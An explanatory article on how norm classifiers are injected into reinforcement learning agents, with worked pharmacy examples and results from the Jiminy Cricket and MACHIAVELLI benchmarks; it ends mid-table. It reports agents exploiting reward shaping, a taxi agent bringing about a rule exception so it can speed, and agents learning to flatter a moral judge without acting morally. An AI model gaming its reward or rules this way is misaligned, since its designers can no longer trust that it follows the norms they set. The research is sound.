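# Ways of Injecting a Learned Norm Model into an Acting Agent's Decisions

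## Where can a norm model enter an agent's decision?

A learned norm model is a classifier or language model that takes a description of behaviour and predicts whether people would judge it wrong. Its output, the norm score, runs from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (wrong). Researchers attach such models to agents, programs that choose actions to complete a task, because the signal that trains an agent usually measures only progress on the task. For example, an agent that earns points for bringing home medicine gets the same points whether it buys the medicine or steals it.

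A norm model's score can enter an agent's decision at several points. The choice of point matters because norm models make mistakes, and a wrong score has different consequences when it slightly lowers the reward than when it forbids an action. Most of the early experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Many use text adventure games, where every action is already a short phrase that a language model can judge.

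### The agent's loop

Suppose an agent has to fetch medicine for a patient. The state is the situation the agent faces, here a pharmacy with an unattended counter, a queue at the till and a locked emergency cabinet. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a task reward, which is a number that measures progress on the errand. The agent then picks its next action.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, meaning all the reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard form, in which $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

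$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. Discounting therefore favours short routes, even when the short route breaks a norm, as it sometimes does. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built a small text game around this conflict. The agent plays a superhero who can stop a bank robbery quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrender.

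The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(\text{action } a \text{ in state } s)$$

Many agents derive the policy from action values, also called Q-values. An action value is the return the agent expects if it takes a given action now and carries on from there:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

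Once the action values are accurate, the agent does best by taking the action with the highest value. While the values are still rough, it also has to try other actions, which is called exploration.

Q-learning is a common way of getting the values right. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) traces it to Watkins and Dayan's work of 1992. After every step the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one, the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

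$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the better-informed figure is always 8, an action's estimate that starts at 0 rises to 4, then 6, then 7, and keeps approaching 8. Because the update includes the value of the next state, a reward at the end of an errand gradually raises the values of the steps that led there, and a penalty gradually lowers them.

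### What norm models learn from

An early norm model was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic that began in 1946 and appears in *Highlights* magazine. The comic shows one boy behaving badly and another behaving well, so every caption is labeled without an annotator. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used the comic to train a classifier, then applied it without further training to descriptions from other sources. The data is small and coarse. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,387 texts from strips of 1995 to 2017, each marked normative or non-normative. It replaces the boys' names with pronouns, since a classifier could otherwise get every label right from the name at the start of the text.

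The ETHICS dataset is about a hundred times larger. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected more than 130,000 examples in five branches of ethics. Later agents relied on the commonsense morality branch, which has about 10,000 scenarios of a sentence or two, written by crowdworkers, and 11,000 longer ones from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed, and they discarded short scenarios on which annotators disagreed. Training on this data therefore exposes a language model such as RoBERTa to few contested cases. The model also learns to take descriptions at face value. For example, the dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do so.

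Delphi took the same approach much further. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations compiled from existing datasets, including ETHICS. Delphi's verdicts shift with context. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States and reports that Delphi has limited cultural awareness.

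A general-purpose language model can now serve as the norm model when given a prompt. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They asked models to estimate the average appropriateness rating, from 0 to 9, that Americans would give each one. GPT-4.5 came closer to the true average than any of the 555 human participants, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of them. The comparison was slightly uneven because the models predicted the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Calling a behaviour inappropriate is also a milder judgement than calling it wrong. Still, the results leave little doubt that current models can predict everyday American norms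 well.

When one of the four models misjudged a scenario, the others tended to miss in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. Consulting a second model therefore removes less error than it would if their errors were independent. In one clear case, people rated reading in church 6.43 out of 9, probably with hymns and scripture in mind, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Converted to norm scores (one minus the rating divided by nine), these are about 0.29 from people and 0.70 from the model. An agent that used the model's score and treated anything above 0.5 as forbidden would refuse to read in church. This is a false alarm, an acceptable action flagged as wrong. The opposite error, a wrong action that gets a low score, is a missed violation.

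Specialised classifiers are still used because an agent may need a score for every option at every step, and small models need little compute. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of the compact model ModernBERT for each kind of misconduct, such as deception or stealing.

### The medicine errand with norm scores

Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) announced Quixote, a method by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison for teaching agents acceptable behaviour from stories. In an account of that work, the World Economic Forum (2016) described a test in which a robot has to pick up drugs from a pharmacy and might rob it if the robot doesn't understand human norms. In the version below, the agent has three options. The task value is the action value the agent has learned from task reward alone.

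| Option | Task value | Norm score | What people would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the medicine from the unattended counter | 8 | 0.9 | wrong |
| B: wait and pay | 6 | 0.1 | acceptable |
| C: break the emergency cabinet | 7 | 0.6 | acceptable, so the score is a false alarm |

Without a norm model, the agent picks A. A perfect model would lead it to pick C, because this is an emergency and the cabinet is there for emergencies. The actual model scores C at 0.6 for much the same reason that ETHICS labels breaking into a building as wrong: the text describes the damage but not what justifies it. An agent that avoids both A and C picks B, which harms nobody but loses one point of task value. How often an agent picks each option depends on where the score enters its decision.

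### Following the score around the loop

Before the agent can choose, it needs a list of possible actions. In a text game that list is far too long to search: Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, put the number of possible commands in the game *Zork I* at around $10^{14}$ per step. A small language model therefore proposes a handful. This is the earliest place for a norm score to act, by removing options before the agent has weighed them. An action mask gives every action above a threshold $\tau$ probability zero, which leaves the list

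$$\mathcal{A}'(s) = \{\,a : n(s,a) \le \tau\,\}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the norm score. A shield does similar work from outside, as a component between agent and environment that blocks or replaces an action it predicts will lead to a violation. Ammanabrolu and colleagues chose a softer version for their agent GALAD. They used Delphi's judgements while training the model that proposes commands, so that disapproved ones seldom reach the list at all.

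Next the agent compares the values of the actions on its list. A norm score can lower some of them at the moment of choice:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\, n(s,a)$$

Policy shaping changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves the reward unchanged. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the norm model's disapproval counts. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) wrote each command as "I" followed by the action and passed that sentence to a RoBERTa model trained on ETHICS. Whenever the score crossed a threshold, they subtracted a fixed 10 from the action value, which is enough to ban the action in practice. Mujtaba and colleagues turn the agent's action values into one probability distribution and the classifier's outputs into another, and let the agent choose from a weighted average of the two.

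Agents built on large language models often have no action values to adjust, but they can write out several versions of what they intend to do. In reranking, the agent generates a few of these candidates, a norm model scores them, and the system executes the one with the best combination of task score and norm score. Reranking can only select from what the agent has proposed, so if every candidate involves stealing the medicine from the counter, the agent will still steal it.

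Once the agent has acted, the environment returns a reward, and here the score can enter as a reward penalty:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, n(s,a)$$

The formula resembles the one for policy shaping, but Q-learning folds the penalty into the action values and passes it back to earlier steps, so the agent may learn to avoid situations in which theft is attractive. The agent must incur the penalty before it can learn from it. There can be several judges, and they need not be neural networks. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a framework in which each moral value has its own judge. Each judge evaluates arguments for and against what the agent did and returns a reward, and the system combines these rewards with the task reward into a single number.

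The last entry point concerns the whole run. Constrained optimisation keeps the norm scores in a separate account, as a cost, and sets a limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t n_t\Big] \le d$$

Training then adjusts the weight on the cost, called a multiplier, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The designer no longer has to guess how many points of reward to deduct for a theft, but does have to specify how much wrongdoing is tolerable. Ammanabrolu and colleagues note that research on safe reinforcement learning usually frames its problem this way.

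### Jiminy Cricket

Comparing these methods requires an environment where the wrong actions are already marked. Jiminy Cricket, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, consists of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally relevant event. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Murder gets 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

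The games are a hard test because their scoring often rewards bad conduct. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral. One game gives points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and helping an old man earns nothing.

The benchmark has three main measures:

- Immorality is the sum of the severity marks for everything bad the agent does to others in one episode, so a theft and an attempted theft make 3.
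- Percent Completion is the share of the still available score that the agent obtains. If a game has 100 points and the agent starts at 40 and reaches 46, it has completed 10%.
- Relative Immorality is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, or the moral cost of one more per cent of progress. In this case it is 0.3.

The ratio is used because an agent that gets further in a game has more opportunities to do wrong, some of them unavoidable. The expert walkthroughs finish the games with an Immorality of 14.12, for a ratio of 0.14. An agent choosing actions at random scores only 2.75 but completes less than 1%, for a ratio of 3.12. The agents trained in 2021 also made little progress, with the baseline completing 3.68% on average. The published comparisons therefore describe behaviour in short stretches of each game, even though the researchers started agents at five different points along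 the walkthroughs to widen the sample.

The labels also call for some caution. They are *pro tanto*, meaning an action counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even when something else outweighs it. Under that rule, breaking the emergency cabinet would probably count against the agent. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 of the marked situations with the preceding turns of play. The workers found 81% of them morally relevant, agreed on good or bad 67% of the time, and matched the complete label only 24% of the time. The GALAD experiments therefore leave severity out of their main measure, and their harm scores can't be compared directly with the 2021 Immorality figures.

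### MACHIAVELLI

In MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023), the agent chooses actions from a menu instead of composing commands. The benchmark contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and thirty of the games form the test set. According to Mujtaba and colleagues, the annotations cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, as well as power-seeking and disutility (harm the agent does to other characters' well-being).

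Games differ widely in how much misconduct they offer, so raw violation counts are hard to compare across games. The benchmark therefore divides an agent's violations by the average for a player who chooses at random, and multiplies by 100. If the random player deceives someone 20 times in a game and the agent does so 30 times, the agent scores 150. A score of 100 matches random play, so it isn't evidence of good behavior. Agents trained only for reward did worse than random, scoring about 162 for all violations combined in the ten games that Mujtaba and colleagues tested. The violation score doesn't measure progress, so it has to be read alongside the points the agent earned.

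In both testbeds, researchers can also give the agent the human annotations instead of a norm model's predictions. Such an oracle would not exist outside a game, but in an experiment it lets researchers separate classifier errors from other causes of failure. If an agent still misbehaves with the oracle's labels, a better classifier will not fix it, because the problem is either how the score enters the decision or a game that offered no decent option.

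## What happens when norm violations are subtracted from the reward?

With a reward penalty, the agent trains on $r' = r - \lambda n$, where $r$ is the task reward, $n$ is the norm-violation score, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The learning algorithm doesn't change, so a penalty is easy to add to an existing agent. But a well-trained agent will still steal if stealing yields the most reward after the penalty.

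### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

For any fixed policy $\pi$, the penalised action value splits into two parts:

$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \lambda\, N_\pi(s,a), \qquad N_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, n(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big]$$

Here $N_\pi$ is the total disapproval the agent can expect from now on, discounted like reward. An action can therefore lose value because of what it leads to, even if the action itself isn't objectionable.

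In the pharmacy example, suppose there is a flat penalty of 3 for any action that scores above 0.5. Taking the medicine from the counter (A) falls from 8 to 5, breaking the cabinet (C) falls from 7 to 4, and waiting to pay (B) stays at 6. The agent's best option inside the shop is now worth 6 instead of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of walking in from the street drops from 7.2 to 5.4. If a more distant pharmacy is worth 5.8 from the same spot, the agent will now go there instead, so the penalty changes where the agent goes as well as what it does when it arrives.

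The agent commits several violations before it learns to prefer paying. Suppose it has already learned the original three values when the penalty takes effect, has a learning rate of 0.5, and always picks the option with the highest estimate. The first penalised theft lowers A to 6.5, so the agent turns to the cabinet, C, whose estimate is still 7. The penalty there lowers C to 5.5, which makes A the highest again. The agent steals a second time, A falls to 5.75, and paying now has the highest estimate.

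Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant violations. Suppose an action earns 2 points now but makes a violation unavoidable ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 3 counts for only about 1.05 when the agent chooses, so it takes the action.

### Why a norm penalty is not ordinary reward shaping

Researchers were adding extra rewards to help agents learn long before norm models existed. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards its goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward over and over.

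Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, concerns rewards built from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the discounted difference:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such a term leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, whatever potential the designer picks. The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Nearly everything cancels:

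$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends, the first term on the right goes to zero as long as the potential is bounded. If it does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, every policy loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking doesn't change. The theorem's converse is that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

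A norm penalty is supposed to change the best policy, so it should not be implemented as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a designer gives the state "has stolen medicine" a potential of −5 and every other state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. On stealing, the agent receives 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. When it leaves that state at the end of the errand, it receives +5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. This cancels the penalty, so stealing is as attractive as before.

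The norm penalty avoids this refund because it depends on the action. Stealing and paying may both end with the medicine in the agent's bag. A potential would treat them alike if they start and end in the same states, while the norm model scores them 0.9 and 0.1. However, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies once the penalty depends on the action. In classical shaping, as Bahrpeyma notes, the agent trains on the altered reward but the original task reward remains the measure of success. A norm penalty is meant to correct the original reward, and whether the altered reward is any better depends on the norm model and on $\lambda$. A designer can still use the theorem to add potential-based hints to the penalised reward, which can speed up learning without changing the trade-off between task and norms.

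### How large should the penalty be?

The table gives the value of each option in the pharmacy under a flat penalty. The last column shows the values when a perfect norm model, which flags only the theft, replaces the faulty one.

| Option | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2.5 | Penalty 1.5, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the medicine from the counter | **8** | **7.5** | 5.5 | 6.5 |
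| B: wait and pay | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 |
| C: break the emergency cabinet | 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | **7** |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent still chooses A, which has the highest score at 7.5. It switches to B only when the penalty exceeds 2, the difference in reward between stealing and paying. No flat penalty makes it choose C, because the faulty model penalizes A and C equally and A's reward before the penalty is one point higher.

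Using the graded score instead of a threshold doesn't help. The three values become $8 - 0.9\lambda$, $6 - 0.1\lambda$ and $7 - 0.6\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2.5$, A and B are both worth 5.75 and C is worth 5.5. The agent steals if $\lambda$ is lower than that and pays if it is higher. Tuning $\lambda$ changes how much the norm model's scores count but can't correct errors in them.

The figure of 2 also applies only to this pharmacy. If a theft would save the agent 20 points, the penalty has to exceed 20. But a penalty that large also stops the agent from breaking the cabinet when doing so is worth 15 points more than anything else, as it might be if the patient is close to death. To work in every case, a fixed penalty has to be larger than the biggest gain from a real violation and smaller than the smallest gain from an acceptable act that the model wrongly flags, and sometimes no such number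 exists. Al Nahian and colleagues found sums of rewards hard to tune for a related reason. One reward can outweigh the other, or the agent can settle on a compromise that neither respects the norms nor finishes the task.

### The penalty in Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every immoral action in their 25 text adventures. One version identified immoral actions with the RoBERTa classifier, and the other used the oracle, which reads the games' annotations. Each agent trained for 15,000 steps from each of the five starting points in every game.

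| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Penalty of 0.5, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Penalty of 0.5, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |

The classifier's penalty cut Immorality by about 31% and the oracle's by about 60%, with almost no loss of progress, so better labels clearly help. The classifier was only 63.4% accurate on a hard test set of commonsense moral questions.

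Wrong labels can't explain the oracle's remaining Immorality of 1.26. Most of those violations were also avoidable, since using the same labels to lower action values directly reduced Immorality to 0.13. The most likely cause is that the 0.5 penalty was too small. Each game has its own maximum score, so the penalty is a different share of that score in each, and it was the same for murder as for attempted theft. The agents may also have still been exploring, since the reported scores for the main agents come from the last 50 episodes of training.

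The direct method subtracted 10, twenty times the reward penalty, so the two methods differed in how strongly the norm score counted as well as in where it was applied. These numbers therefore don't show that the reward is a poor place for a norm score. A reward penalty of 10 might have come much closer to the direct method's results.

Hendrycks and colleagues do see one basic advantage in the penalty, which is that it comes after the action and so can reflect what happened. For example, the harmless-sounding command "open the valve" might flood a cellar with people inside. A score calculated before the agent chooses can't include the flood unless somebody predicts it. This advantage had little effect in practice because the classifier's only input was a short sentence made from the command. The researchers suggested that future agents combine the two methods.

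### Multiplying the reward by the norm score

Al Nahian and colleagues used the norm score as a multiplier in three small text worlds they built. Superhero World is the bank robbery with a short violent route and a longer peaceful one. In Playground World, the agent is on a sports team and has to collect its gear, put it on, attend the team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, though the task requires neither. In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns reward by finding and stamping forms. It can stop to help a customer or colleague, but each time it does, a random form stops earning reward.

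The norm model was the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*. To keep their own wording from deciding the result, the researchers had crowdworkers describe every action, kept three descriptions of each, and drew one at random at every step. For each description the classifier produces two raw numbers, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for "normative" and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ for "non-normative". The agent GG-pos multiplies the task reward by the first, and GG-mix multiplies it by the difference:

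$$\text{GG-pos:}\quad r' = r \times L_{\text{norm}} \qquad\qquad \text{GG-mix:}\quad r' = r \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

Suppose stamping a form earns 1 point and the classifier outputs 1.5 and 0.5. GG-pos receives 1.5 points and GG-mix receives 1. Now suppose the agent helps a customer, the task reward is 0, and the classifier outputs 3 and 0.2, which indicates strong approval. Both agents receive 0, because the classifier's outputs have no direct effect on an action that earns no task reward.

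This matches what happened in Clerk World, where GG-pos and GG-mix learned to perform almost no altruistic acts. The researchers thought the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. But under their formula, helping earns exactly zero when it happens and reduces what the agent can earn later, so a capable learner will give it up. The study's third agent, GG-shaped, which adjusts the choice of action instead of the reward, helped far more often.

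In Playground World, about 40% of GG-pos's normative and task actions were normative ones, such as helping teammates, although the task didn't reward them. The agent trained on task reward alone learned to skip them. Kindness takes only a little time in Playground World, so an agent has less reason to unlearn it there than in Clerk World. That doesn't explain why the two agents differed, and the experiment wasn't designed to test why.

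Multiplication worked best in Superhero World. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route, while the agent without a norm model preferred the violent one. Both routes include rewarded steps, so the classifier's scores can scale the reward on either one. Even so, the classifier was unreliable. On average, it rated shooting the robbers as slightly more normative than non-normative (0.324 against 0.289) and walking south as more non-normative than normative (0.365 against 0.279). When the researchers trained GG-mix on one fixed set of descriptions at a time, the agent strongly preferred good conduct with two of the sets. The third set contained several misclassified phrases, and with it the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions.

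Multiplying the reward also causes a problem when the task reward is negative, because approving a step can increase its penalty. If a step's reward is -1 and the classifier's multiplier for an approved step is 2, the reward becomes -2.

### Keeping violations out of the reward

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz argues against penalising violations by either subtraction or multiplication. If task rewards have no upper bound, a large enough one will outweigh any penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation changes a negative reward to zero and makes two violations no worse than one. Alcaraz helped design AJAR, which includes its judges' scores in the reward, but criticises it in the thesis for treating compliance as something to trade against the task.

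Its replacement, π-NoCCHIO, still has a judge that produces a training signal. The judge is a set of explicit rules that first turns the new state into facts, such as "on the road" or "parking spot near". Models of the stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, then use those facts to generate arguments about whether each norm applies. For example, the company's model may generate the argument that a taxi may stop on the road, and the police model the counterargument that there is parking nearby. If the norm still applies after these arguments are resolved and the agent has broken it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise, it returns 0.

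The agent learns two action values, one for task reward and one for expected violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the most task reward. In the thesis's example, stopping on the road to collect a customer is worth 100 but breaks a norm, while driving to the parking spot at 50 km/h is worth 60 and breaks none, so the agent drives to the parking spot. Nobody has to decide how much reward would offset a violation. For tasks of limited length, Alcaraz also advises against discounting violations, so that later ones count as much as earlier ones.

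On a ten-by-ten grid with three norms, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating any norm. In a variant where idling carried no penalty, the agent waited until evening to make the trip, because the rules let a taxi speed in the evening if its passenger is running late. The thesis calls this norm avoidance, meaning that the agent brings about the exception in order to use it.

Strict priority works well when the judge is correct. In the pharmacy, someone could add an exception for emergencies, and the agent would correctly break the cabinet. With the faulty classifier as judge, the false alarm on C would decide the agent's action however urgent the case, whereas under a penalty a large enough task reward can still override it. Alcaraz's softer version allows a set margin of expected violations. With a margin of one, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement.

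### Language models as moral judges

When the agent is itself a language model, a second language model can read its reasoning and mark it. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained agents this way on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. An earlier method, by Tennant and colleagues, had added a moral reward for the action to the game's payoff. Singh rewarded the reasoning instead:

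$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \beta\, R_{\text{reasoning}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the second term by scoring the agent's reasoning from 0 to 4 on four criteria, including whether the argument kept to its moral framework and whether the action followed from the argument.

A judge of this kind can fail by giving every move nearly the same bonus, because the bonus then can't favour one move over another. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the reasoning reward had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and Singh concludes that such training teaches a model to talk morally without acting morally. The standard deviation was higher for larger models, reaching 0.05 at 27 billion parameters. Even then, an agent may learn to produce features the judge rewards, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories. It may also drift towards the moral views reflected in the judge's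 scores, which nobody had checked against human opinion. After training, the 27-billion-parameter model chose slightly less harmful options in 30 test scenarios, but its accuracy on ETHICS questions fell from 78% to 66.5%.

*MoralReason* (2025) rewards the decision and the reasoning together, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with example arguments from utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics. Trained agents could apply a chosen framework to new scenarios. Applying a chosen framework is a narrower aim than predicting what most people would call wrong, but it gives the judge a clear standard for scoring.

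High scores for moral arguments don't guarantee good moral judgement, however. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote moral arguments and compared them in a tournament, and the results determined its reward. Its ratings of the arguments were similar to those of human annotators. The researchers also used a logic solver to confirm that the duties in each dilemma conflicted, so that the model couldn't earn reward with an easy compromise. Training made the model's verdicts more consistent but didn't improve them.

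A reward, whatever its source, indicates how bad an action was but not what was bad about it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a moral judge, which may be a person, to name the obligation the agent should have followed. In one bridge scenario, two obligations conflict and the agent at first picks between them at random. After the judge corrects it, the agent ranks rescuing people higher whenever the same two obligations conflict, without anyone having to tune a penalty.

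## What happens when the value of a disapproved action is lowered?

Policy shaping lowers the value of a disapproved action when the agent is choosing what to do, so it can steer the agent away from its first theft. By contrast, an agent trained with a reward penalty has to break a norm before it can learn from the penalty. Policy shaping comes from research on human trainers, and some of its original assumptions don't hold for norms.

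### From human trainers to norm models

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of using a person's feedback to guide an agent. A trainer watched one agent practise and signalled approval or disapproval, and a program called TAMER learned to predict those reactions. The predictions were then passed to a second agent, which had to rock a car back and forth between two hills until it had enough momentum to climb one. Some methods added the prediction to the reward, and others used it to set the starting action values. Adding the prediction to the action values only when the agent chose an action produced the highest total reward over 500 attempts.

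In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and compared the four most successful methods at a range of strengths. The two that changed only the agent's choice of action again did best. Adding the prediction to the reward made no significant difference on the pole task. One reason may be that trainers consider an action's long-term effects when judging it, so their approval resembles an action value more than a reward.

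That argument is weaker for a norm classifier, which often receives one short sentence and no information about what follows. Knox and Stone also treated the trainer's opinion as a hint. They measured success only by task reward, and in their 2010 experiments they reduced the hint's weight by 2% after every attempt, which leaves about 13% after a hundred. But a norm model's disapproval has to last even after the agent learns that stealing increases its reward.

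The name comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*. They objected to turning a trainer's "right" or "wrong" into points, since nobody knows how many points a "wrong" is worth. Their algorithm, Advise, turns the labels into a probability instead. Suppose each label is correct with probability $C$, and an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels. Taken on its own, the probability that the action is a good one is

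$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If 80% of labels are correct, one "wrong" label puts the probability that the action is right at 0.2, and two put it at about 0.06. If only 55% are correct, two "wrong" labels still leave it at 0.40. The agent multiplies the policy based on these probabilities by the one it has learned from experience, so unreliable feedback has little influence.

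Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer. They also varied the size of the bonus or penalty that the older method adds to the action values. In Pac-Man, an adjustment of 1,000 points helped when 80% of the trainer's labels were correct. When 55% were correct, the same adjustment made the agent learn far worse than it would have without the trainer, and the best adjustment was zero.

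Both methods still needed a person to comment on the agent's actions. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to generalize from such comments. A norm model instead learns from texts that people wrote or labeled in advance, so nobody has to watch the agent.

### Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping

Hendrycks and colleagues called their version Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping, or CMPS. It subtracts a fixed amount from the value of any action whose norm score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

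$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\,n(s,a) > \tau\,], \qquad \lambda = 10$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. (The strength is $\gamma$ in the original paper, but $\lambda$ here to avoid confusion with the discount factor.) The threshold for the RoBERTa classifier was 0.39. The researchers generated 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs and set the threshold where the classifier flagged 10% of the acceptable ones. The threshold therefore depended on the games' annotations, although the classifier was not trained on them.

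The table applies the rule to the medicine errand, next to a "soft" version that subtracts $\lambda$ times the raw score.

| Option | Norm score | Task value | Threshold, λ = 10 | Soft, λ = 10 | Soft, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the medicine from the counter | 0.9 | **8** | −2 | −1 | **6.2** |
| B: wait and pay | 0.1 | 6 | **6** | **5** | 5.8 |
| C: break the emergency cabinet | 0.6 | 7 | −3 | 1 | 5.8 |

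At a strength of 10, both versions lead the agent to pay. At a strength of 2, the soft version is too weak and the agent steals again. Neither version leads it to the cabinet at either strength, because lowering action values, like penalizing rewards, can't correct a false alarm.

If an agent always takes the highest-valued action, subtracting 10 from the value of flagged actions effectively bans them, unless a flagged action's original value is more than 10 above that of the best unflagged action. In the pharmacy example, the difference is only 2, so the agent won't take the flagged action.

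CALM, the agent in these experiments, draws each action at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, so it doesn't always take the highest-valued one. Without shaping, it would steal 67% of the time, break the cabinet 24% of the time and pay 9% of the time. With the threshold rule, it pays more than 99.9% of the time. But if a flagged action led an unflagged one by 7 points before the penalty, the agent would still choose the flagged action about 5% of the time when drawing between those two.

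This way of drawing actions also connects subtraction with the multiplication in Advise:

$$e^{Q-\lambda} = e^{Q}\cdot e^{-\lambda}$$

Subtracting 10 from a flagged action's value cuts its odds of being chosen by a factor of about 22,000. In Advise, a single "wrong" label has that much effect only if labels are correct 99.995% of the time. The CMPS classifier was far less accurate.

Even so, the ban fails in two cases. If the classifier flags every command on the list, they all lose 10 points, so their order stays the same and the agent acts as it would without a norm model. CALM also tries another command whenever the game replies that the last one made no sense, so if all the unflagged commands are nonsense, it tries the flagged ones.

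### What CMPS achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues used the same set-up as for the reward penalty, with 125 runs per method (25 games from five starting points).

| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
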